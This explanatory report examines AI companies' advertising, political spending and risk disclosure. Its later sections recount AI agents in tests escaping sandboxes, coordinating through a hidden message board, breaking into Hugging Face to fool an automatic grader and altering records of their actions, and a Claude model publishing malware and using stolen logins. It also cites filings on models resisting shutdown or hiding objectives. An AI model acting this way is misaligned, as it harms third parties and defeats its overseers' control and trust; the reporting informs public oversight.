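A widely repeated figure for AI advertising in 2025, $759 million, is the sum of two estimates. *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* (Abdullahi, 2026) attributes both to The Wall Street Journal. The tracking firm iSpot estimated that companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity spent $333.6 million on scheduled (linear) television advertising in the United States, 43% more than in 2024. Sensor Tower, another tracking firm, estimated that the same companies spent $426 million on digital advertising, more than triple the 2024 figure. If both estimates are right, total spending at least doubled in a year.

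The $333.6 million total leaves out Meta, one of the largest advertisers, which spent $65.7 million. Marketing Brew (2026), a trade publication, obtained iSpot's figures for individual companies, and those for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic alone add up to exactly $333.6 million.

| Company | US television advertising, 2025 | 1 January–20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
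| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |

In less than a third of 2026, these five companies spent two-thirds as much on television as in all of 2025. They may not have kept up that pace, because the Super Bowl and the Winter Olympics both fell in February.

Other estimates differ because they cover different companies and media. Digiday's *Facing ‘AI slop’ and a trust problem* cites an estimate from the research firm MediaRadar that a group including Microsoft, Meta and Google spent more than $473 million in 2025. Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* cites Sensor Tower's estimate that AI brands spent $424 million on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than three times as much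 as a year earlier. All of these are outsiders' estimates. They are good evidence that the companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year and that the amount is rising fast, but the $759 million figure is only approximate.

### What the Super Bowl advertisements said

The Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, has the most expensive advertising time on US television. In February 2026 a 30-second slot cost $8 million on average, and a handful sold for more than $10 million, according to Fortune (2026). Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* cites iSpot's count of 15 commercials, out of 66, that were either for AI companies or made with AI. A snack advertisement would count if its makers had used AI to produce the pictures, so the number that promoted AI may be well below 15. EMARKETER's *AI took center stage at Super Bowl LX* gives what is evidently the same count as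 23% of advertisements that "featured AI", without separating advertisements for AI companies from those made with AI.

Amazon came closest to mentioning the gravest danger. Its commercial for Alexa+, a voice assistant, showed the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining ways Alexa might kill him. The joke depends on viewers already knowing the idea of a murderous machine, as many do from films. The commercial gives no information about whether the idea has any basis and, if anything, suggests that only a rather silly person would worry.

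OpenAI advertised Codex, its tool for writing software, with the message that anyone can build things with AI. Google showed a mother and son using its Gemini model to picture their new home, Microsoft presented its Copilot assistant as a way to lighten the workload, and Meta showed athletes in its smart glasses. The trade press's descriptions of these four advertisements mention no risks. In Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses*, Peter Lazarus, who sold the advertising time for the broadcaster NBCUniversal, said the AI commercials were about "how AI can improve your life". A year earlier, OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial had compared AI to the invention of the light bulb.

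Anthropic's campaign for its chatbot, Claude, was the exception because it was about something that could go wrong. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, describes four satirical films titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". Their tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI was about to sell advertising inside ChatGPT, and Anthropic argued in a blog post that a company should not use the intimate things people tell chatbots to sell them products.

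Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the films funny but "clearly dishonest". The tagline was true, but the titles imply that advertisements in a chatbot would deceive its users. The films did not mention that OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from the answers. Even so, Anthropic told people something that might affect which chatbot they choose, which is more than its competitors did. Anthropic could also claim to be better than its main rival on this risk. Companies have a reason to advertise such risks, but not those that all chatbots share, such as giving wrong medical advice.

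AI.com, a new service for personal AI agents, went furthest in using powerful AI as a selling point. The California Tech's *The Frontier Myth in Motion* (2026) describes its commercial, in which two meteors collide and the words "AGI is coming. Get your @handle now." appear. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Many of the researchers who warn of catastrophe worry about AGI and what comes after it.

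Someone who knew OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only from their Super Bowl advertisements would not have known that the heads of all three companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The commercials may not have persuaded many people either. The analytics firm Meltwater found that nearly half of the online mentions of the AI commercials were negative, a far more critical reception than other Super Bowl advertisements got. But the AI commercials accounted for only 6% of all mentions of the game's advertising, and people who post about commercials are not typical of those who watch them.

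### Selling AI to people who dislike it

Later in 2026, agencies lowered their ambitions. Nika Rastakhiz, head of strategy at Mother LA, which made Anthropic's Super Bowl films, said strategists were aiming for "a couple notches above apathy". In Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* she described looking for uses that nobody could object to, such as a tool that helps rescue stray dogs. She wanted people who had not already decided against AI to concede that this one use was not bad. She thought too much enthusiasm alienates people and too much apology makes a brand look unsure of itself.

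Howard Laubscher of the agency VML recommended that advertisements describe what a product does without using the word "AI", because its connotations are "completely negative". For many purchases, this would tell buyers what they need to know, such as whether a camera takes sharp pictures. But it would also make it harder for people to connect what they hear about AI with the products they use. Some people are already unsure whether they read AI summaries in their search results.

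Patricia McDonald, a strategist at the agency Dentsu, thought that companies could acknowledge people's worries playfully, as several had done at the Super Bowl. But the brand consultant Morgan Seamark said in Digiday that the way to counter distrust was to "overwhelm those negative associations with new positive ones".

Some advertisements address a fear about AI without mentioning it. Andrew Stirk, Anthropic's head of brand marketing, said the company wanted to show a tool that extends people's thinking rather than doing it for them. The message is well chosen, because many Americans fear that AI erodes human abilities. But it is a claim about how the product affects its users, and a commercial offers no evidence for it. The billboards that Anthropic put up around San Francisco in May 2025 also offered no evidence for their promise of "AI that you can trust".

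This is normal for advertising. The agencies' job is to improve how people feel about a product, and they said so openly. People who saw many of these commercials would learn what AI can do for them, and might feel better about it, but would learn nothing that would help them judge its risks.

### Should an advertisement carry a warning?

Companies have a reasonable case for leaving risks out of their advertisements. An advertisement introduces a product, and people can read about its limits when they sign up. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, told The Verge that the company's 2025 commercial had to be relevant to "tens of millions of people who have no familiarity with AI". VAB, a television advertising trade body, reprinted the remark. A chatbot's weaknesses are hard to explain in half a minute to someone who has never seen one. Car makers don't recite accident statistics in their commercials.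 A warning about extinction risk would not help anyone choose between chatbots.

US law doesn't accept this argument for prescription drugs. A television commercial that says what a drug treats must also present its main risks. The FDA, which enforces the rule, exempts "reminder" advertisements that give a drug's name without saying what it is for. The principle is that a company that claims a benefit must also mention the harm that comes with it.

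Drug companies have kept advertising on television under this rule, so lack of time cannot be the whole objection. A chatbot commercial could say, "It can be wrong about your health. Check with a doctor before acting on its advice." Reading that aloud takes about six seconds, a fifth of a 30-second slot. Advertisers would resent losing that time, but they would still have about 24 seconds for the product.

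The comparison with drug commercials is also weaker because no US regulator approves a label listing a chatbot's risks. Before a drug goes on sale, the FDA reviews trials and approves such a label, and the commercial takes its warnings from it. For chatbots, somebody would have to decide which risks to mention, and how often a chatbot gives harmful advice depends on what people ask and on the model, which may change within months. Companies would probably choose bland warnings if they wrote their own, and viewers would stop listening if a law required the warnings to list every conceivable risk. Fischhoff's example of the artery operation suggests that a short warning, limited to the few risks that change decisions, would do more good.

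The case for a warning is stronger for chatbot advertisements in one respect, because a patient needs a doctor's prescription to get a drug, and the doctor can correct what the commercial left out. A viewer can use a chatbot without consulting anyone, and many people already ask chatbots for medical advice. Sensor Tower also found that spending on health and wellness advertisements that use AI-related terms was 165% higher in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier. These advertisements are much more like drug commercials than a film about a family's new home is.

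A rule modelled on drug advertising would therefore have changed the Super Bowl commercials very little. Google's commercial about imagining a living room would hardly have needed a warning. OpenAI might have had to add that software written by AI can contain faults. The rule would matter most for products that claim to help with health, money or children, where a wrong answer can do serious damage before anyone notices.

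Even a strict rule leaves gaps. In 2025 Fortune criticised a Super Bowl commercial by Hims & Hers, an online health company, for its handling of FDA warnings about compounded weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves. But critics could compare that commercial with official warnings. AI companies must follow the general law against deceptive advertising, and courts can examine their safety claims if someone sues, but no rule requires the companies to mention a risk.

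Companies are right that a chatbot commercial is about a product and need not discuss extinction risk, though voters then have to learn about the larger dangers elsewhere. The argument is weak when an advertisement invites people to rely on the product for something important. It does not apply to the messages to voters that the industry's supporters also pay for.

### Who pays for Leading the Future

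Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), it began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and described itself as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". It is run by two political operatives, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, who is a Democrat.

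Super PACs must publish their donors' names. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, from June 2026, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is another backer, according to the newsletter Nonzero. By June the super PAC and its affiliates had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertisements and had tens of millions left.

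Its sister organisation, Build American AI, is a non-profit that campaigns on issues. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported its launch that October and its plans for advertisements favouring federal AI rules over state ones. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer that Leading the Future funds it. Some of the money can be traced through the super PAC's filings, but non-profits of this type don't have to disclose their donors, so Build American AI need not say whether it has others.

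These sums are small compared with spending on product advertising. The two groups spent $10 million on a campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws, while Google alone spent 19 times as much on television commercials in 2025. But political campaigns can concentrate their advertising in a few districts or states, so voters there may see a lot of it.

### What the groups say about regulation, data centres and China

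The message on regulation was that separate state laws would create a "patchwork" and that Congress should set one standard. This is a legitimate argument, since a company that operates in 50 states may face 50 sets of rules. Opponents fear that a weak federal law would override stronger state laws. Voters need to know both points to judge the proposal.

The groups then changed their position. Leading the Future spent millions opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. It later endorsed the act. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315, after it had passed. Groups may change their minds, and state laws may be easier to accept once several of them are consistent. But voters who had heard that Bores's approach was harmful might reasonably have wanted to know that the group that had opposed him now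 supported his law.

In late summer 2026, Build American AI turned its advertising to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the group was spending millions of dollars on advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The group told Bloomberg that Americans would lose well-paid jobs and communities would weaken if investment were driven away, and that the country should not let "the loudest and most extreme voices" decide its future.

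Data centres bring investment and construction work, but the description of their opponents as extreme is wrong. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in August that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their own area, considerably more than in March, though some of them may be happy for the centres to be built elsewhere.

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on an influencer campaign about China, which she learned of when its organisers offered to pay her to take part. The agency SM4 ran the campaign for Build American AI. An SM4 employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. According to Obsolete, a newsletter strongly critical of the industry, marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to people who would present China's technological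 rise as a threat.

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* gives more of WIRED's findings. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. One creator stood in front of an American flag and described how AI helped her in daily life. In the second phase, the agencies wanted influencers to say that China's progress threatened American jobs, personal data and national security, preferably while cooking or looking after children. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article about the campaign, quotes a sample script that ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" It adds that the agency wanted women with left-leaning audiences. Some influencers took the money, and others refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to post political messages.

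The campaign's message was more one-sided than false. Competition with China is real and reasonable to worry about, but the campaign told people that China's AI might take their jobs, although American AI could do that just as well. It also gave viewers a reason to want faster development without mentioning that some researchers consider speed itself a danger. The more serious problem was that viewers thought they were hearing a mother's opinion when an agency had suggested the script.

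### Fake reporters and fake "doomers"

"Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Nonzero says Leamer's posts often portray influential critics of AI negatively, and it believes this is part of his job. He posts under his own name, so readers can at least look up who he works for. In two other cases, readers could not do this.

In the first case, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received emailed questions from a reporter named Michael Chen. Calvin grew suspicious because the questions were loaded and Chen would accept only written answers. He forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded that AI had produced the email, the reporter and nearly everything on the news site that Chen claimed to write for. *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing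 as journalists*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the site had run nearly 100 articles, with real quotations from people who had answered the fake reporters.

The published link to Leading the Future is indirect. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) summarizes Johnston's account, in which the site had its closest ties to the public relations agency Novus Public Affairs. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory has connections with the super PAC. These ties alone would prove little, but Leading the Future acknowledged that one of its third-party vendors appeared to have used the site. It said this happened without its knowledge and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

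Lorenz and Johnston uncovered the second case a few weeks after the WIRED article. They connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. The "John Doomer" account said that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and boasted of trying to sabotage data centres by mailing dryer lint to technology companies. One of its posts, published two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People connected with the super PAC have blamed that sort of language for attacks on Altman.

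Build American AI then admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several of the anonymous accounts, according to Transformer. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, argues in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that the accounts were a deliberate attempt to make the industry's critics look violent. It also reports that almost the only people who spread the accounts' posts were OpenAI executive Jason Kwon and affiliates of Leading the Future, including Vlasto. The admission doesn't show that the people in charge approved the violent posts, or what the vendor hoped to achieve with them.

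Whatever the motive behind it, the "John Doomer" account would have given readers the impression that people who worry about AI are unhinged and dangerous. Readers who already agreed with the account might have thought that violence was normal among people who shared their fears. Probably few people saw the posts if hardly anyone outside the industry's circle shared them.

### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

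OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, stated that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It said that OpenAI had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It also said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the super PAC nor had any insight into its operations. The post called on groups that campaign on AI to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Build American AI's admission about the anonymous accounts came days later.

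Earlier in the year, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company does not give to such groups because it wants to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Lehane had also advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates, but OpenAI said he was no longer involved.

Leamer gave a different account in text messages to Transformer in May, saying that four entities, including OpenAI, funded his project. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

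These statements can be reconciled. Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. The Brockmans may never have given money directly to Build American AI, but they gave $25 million to the super PAC that, according to Leamer, funds it. OpenAI's denial can therefore be accurate about the company's own money even if a large part of the funding comes from its president. Brockman told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, so "personal capacity" does not fully describe them.

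OpenAI's critics also overstate its link to the super PAC. Tom's Hardware calls the group an "OpenAI super PAC", and The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names OpenAI as a funder in its headline. However, the published donations come from individuals. Andreessen Horowitz's founders have given twice as much as the Brockmans and have opposed state laws that OpenAI now supports. It would be fair to say that OpenAI's president is one of the super PAC's largest donors, that an OpenAI executive helped set it up, and that OpenAI says it does not control the group.

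Few people in Washington seem to distinguish between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, as saying that congressional offices regularly tell people what "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If legislators' staff confuse the two, ordinary viewers probably do too.

### Anthropic's money and Public First Action

Early in 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for more regulation of AI. (Public First, the London firm that polled Americans for Politico, is a different organisation.) A publicly announced donation from the company itself is more open than one from an executive in a "personal capacity".

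Public First's message deserves the same scrutiny as Leading the Future's. According to Transformer, the group has told voters that its candidates will stand up to corporate AI interests. Its funding includes $20 million from Anthropic, which is an AI company. The claim can still be true, since Anthropic may well want rules that bind itself. But rules can also favour a company that already meets them, because its competitors have to catch up. Voters would probably want to know that an AI company is a major donor to the group.

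Transformer also found that two of the group's candidates, Allred and Mealer, had little public record on AI. Mealer's campaign website mentioned only American dominance in critical technology. A Public First representative said that both had expressed "strong views" on AI in private, which voters cannot check. In North Carolina, Public First's Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy, spent $1.62 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee. Both camps have thus asked voters to support or reject candidates over AI while omitting facts directly relevant to the choice.

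The two sides have not behaved in the same way, however. Nobody appears to have found fake reporters or anonymous accounts working for Public First. This may be partly because the watchdogs who exposed these methods investigate the industry and have less reason to examine groups that want to regulate it. But Build American AI's own admission is evidence regardless of who was investigating, and nothing comparable is known about Public First. Campaign groups that warn about AI also pay for advertisements and influencers, and should meet the same standard of disclosure.

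### What viewers learn about who paid

A US election advertisement from a super PAC must name the committee that paid for it, and a broadcaster must identify the sponsor of a paid message. Neither rule requires a national television advertisement to name the people or companies that fund the sponsor. The rules for paid political posts by influencers are even looser.

| Message | What the audience can see about the payer | Where the money came from | Source |
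|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot commercials | The company's name | The company | Marketing Brew |
| Leading the Future's election advertisements | The committee's name | The Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and others, listed in public filings | Transformer |
| Build American AI's television advertisements | The group's name | Leading the Future, according to Leamer; no duty to name donors | Transformer |
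| Influencers' videos about AI and China | Sometimes a label marking an advertisement, often without the funder's name | Build American AI, through agencies | IBTimes UK |
| Anonymous accounts on X | Nothing | A vendor of Build American AI | Transformer |
| Election advertisements by Public First's affiliates | The committee's name | Public First's network; Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million | Gold |

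Both camps' television ads leave viewers about equally uninformed about who is funding them. The names "Leading the Future" and "Jobs and Democracy" could belong to almost any group, and neither mentions AI. A viewer who looked up Leading the Future's donors would find the Brockmans. She might need to know about Anthropic's announcement already to connect the company to Jobs and Democracy, because a super PAC that receives money from a non-profit has to name only the non-profit.

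The influencers' videos omit something more basic, which is who paid for them. An advertisement label shows that someone paid, but a viewer who sees a creator praising AI will probably assume that the payer is selling an app, rather than that it is a political group with an interest in how Congress regulates the industry. Every caption had room for a line such as "Paid for by Build American AI, which is funded by a super PAC backed by tech investors."

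## What do companies disclose about danger outside their advertising?

AI companies publish a lot about what can go wrong with their products, but hardly any of it where their customers would see it. Anthropic has told investors that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and OpenAI has explained in detail how its agents broke into another company. Both did so in documents written for specialists. Someone who only uses a chatbot sees little more than a one-line reminder that it can make mistakes.

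### System cards, safety frameworks and the line under the chat box

The leading companies usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting its tests, abilities and risks. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long. Some findings in these documents would interest general readers. A later Anthropic report repeats two: one Claude model reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another searched for users' login details. But readers have to find such examples among test results that mean little to anyone outside the field.

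No one seems to have published figures on how many people read system cards. The most likely readers are researchers, software developers and journalists. Most other people will learn what a card contains only if a journalist writes about it.

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what the company promises to do if a model has them. The company can rewrite the framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A voter reassured by an older framework would now be wrong about what the company promises.

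The warning most people see is inside the product. ChatGPT has long shown the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." near the box where people type. This is easier to find and understand than anything else the companies publish about risk, but it contains little information. The same words appear beneath a recipe and beneath an answer about chest pain, with no indication of how often the chatbot gets either wrong. People also tend to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

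### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. US law requires the prospectus to describe the material risks of buying the shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Alongside ordinary business risks, the filing lists the possibility that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

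Other admissions are more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is concerned about its growing reliance on its own models, which write much of its code and do some of its safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could undermine that research. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that models' abilities may advance faster than the company can develop safety measures, which matters to anyone deciding whether to let AI companies regulate themselves.

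The filing does much worse on the other two tests. Mills puts the risk section at 69,800 words, which would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. None of the passages quoted in the three news reports gives a probability, and the word "could" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and an even one. Companies also have a legal reason to list everything, because shareholders can sue over a risk that was left out but can hardly complain about one that was included. And the law is concerned with damage to the investment. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that being unable to put adequate safety measures in place "could adversely affect our business".

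Securities regulators require a company whose risk section is longer than 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages, because investors are unlikely to read the whole section. AI companies have no similar duty to summarise their technical documents for the people who use their products.

The journalists Mills and Nolan both reported on the filing the day it was made and led with the threat to humanity. Some detail was inevitably lost. Someone who saw only the headlines would not know that Anthropic linked the existential danger particularly to AI that people misuse, weaponize or allow to act with great autonomy.

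### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident is the best documented case of a company explaining its own serious failure. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of problems in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

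OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Anyone who read only the title might have thought that OpenAI had come to help. In the text, OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". But OpenAI wrote the statement for security specialists. It described part of the escape as "a series of privilege escalation and lateral movement actions", which means that the agents gave themselves more powers and moved from one machine to another.

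OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It disclosed that in late May one of its own teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In July, security staff repairing a server wiped the board without realising what it was for, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

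Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own agents had carried out the attack.

| Date, 2026 | What happened | What the public could learn from it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet | Nothing | OpenAI |
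| 5–8 July | OpenAI repaired the server, wiped the message board and resumed tests | Nothing | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face was at its height | Nothing | Forlini |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | An AI agent had done it, but not whose | Forlini |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its first statement | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 28 July | OpenAI updated the statement | Agents had also used accounts on four other services | OpenAI |
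| 5 August | OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference | Agents had cooperated through a message board | Forlini |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a 37-page report, and outside researchers a 91-page one | OpenAI had missed signs since May | Forlini |

OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but OpenAI didn't give the date of the alert, 19 July, which was about a week after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had made it public.

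The August documents are far more informative, though they also have gaps. OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the 91-page report. They examined only the week from 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked them to look at that period.

### What the press and ChatGPT's users heard

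Many reporters, including Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the word "rogue", which doesn't appear in OpenAI's July statement. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected to the word in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating.

Woodward was right that nothing pointed to malice, and "rogue" exaggerates the agents' behaviour. But he was speaking the day after the first statement, and the August evidence makes his description, "it was asked to do something, and it did it", look too mild. One agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the group went ahead. Other agents altered the records of what they had done, and some refused to take part.

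First explanations also spread before anyone could check them. In July, OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general repeated this explanation in a letter to Sam Altman, saying that the agent meant to "steal an answer key". Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marker worked so that they could fool it. The attorneys general had relied on news reports and on what the two companies had published, and ordinary voters could hardly have had better sources.

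By late August, some of the coverage focused on OpenAI's conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed signals in its headline, and Forlini stressed that the company did not learn of the attack for a week. This is probably the most useful part of the story for a voter, because a law can require better supervision.

An unsigned website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, tells the story in a way anyone can understand in under a minute. It reports that 700 agents hacked into a company, 20 wondered whether it was wrong, three considered warning humans and none did. This account is a little too definite, as the site's own notes make clear. METR looked for attempts to warn humans and found no evidence of any, but the records cover only 1,206 of the thousands of agents OpenAI tested.

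OpenAI addressed neither of its two posts about the events to ChatGPT's users. The August post contains one sentence for customers, assuring them that the events "did not affect OpenAI customer data, product functionality, or availability". Neither post mentions a notice inside ChatGPT. That is defensible for users who only want a chatbot for recipes or homework, but less so for those about to give an AI agent access to their email and bank account, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, has since gone on sale. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls in place, the tendency to break into systems fell more than a hundredfold. This result is relevant and partly reassuring to those users, but it appears well down a post of several thousand words, in a passage about "safeguard coverage in internal evaluations".

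A notice of about 40 words would have been enough to tell users the main facts: "In July, AI agents we were testing broke into another company's computers. We did not realise for about a week. Your data was not affected. ChatGPT has safeguards that the test did not have. Read more here." Users who are also voters could have followed the link for more detail.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents of its own in a review of 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and broken into a real organisation's systems. In September the company published a much longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. By then it had searched about 481 million records of model activity and found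 nothing else as serious.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to find a secret code on a simulated network. It published a malicious program on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install software for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed the program, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude kept writing in its reasoning that none of this was real.

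Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, which is unusual. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite plenty of contrary evidence. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

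The September report also shows that even customers who read a system card in full cannot learn of dangers the company has not found. Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier cards, but its checks before release did not show that it could become so severe.

Anthropic was more open than OpenAI in two ways. It released the full record of the Mythos 5 case, whereas OpenAI published excerpts, and it gave METR access to material from outside the period of the incidents. But it disclosed the January incident about eight months after it happened, because nobody had noticed it earlier. The September report is roughly 20,000 words long. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* called an earlier Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), "classic corpo-speak" for blaming a "failure of operational security". The post also mentions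 a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### What the law requires

Companies made nearly all of these incident disclosures voluntarily. After the Hugging Face attack, Congressman Greg Casar called for a law requiring companies to disclose such incidents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*. Europe and California already have disclosure rules for advanced AI, but under them companies report much of the information to officials rather than to the public.

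The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them. They must give this documentation to regulators on request and pass some of it to businesses that build on the models. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary of the training data, and people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. A voluntary code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, commits companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and test results where these are needed to reduce risk. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an accident during an internal test.

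California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

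SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, however. Most events that count as a "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tampered with records, so lawyers could argue the case either way. Even when a company must report an incident, it reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and not to the public. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

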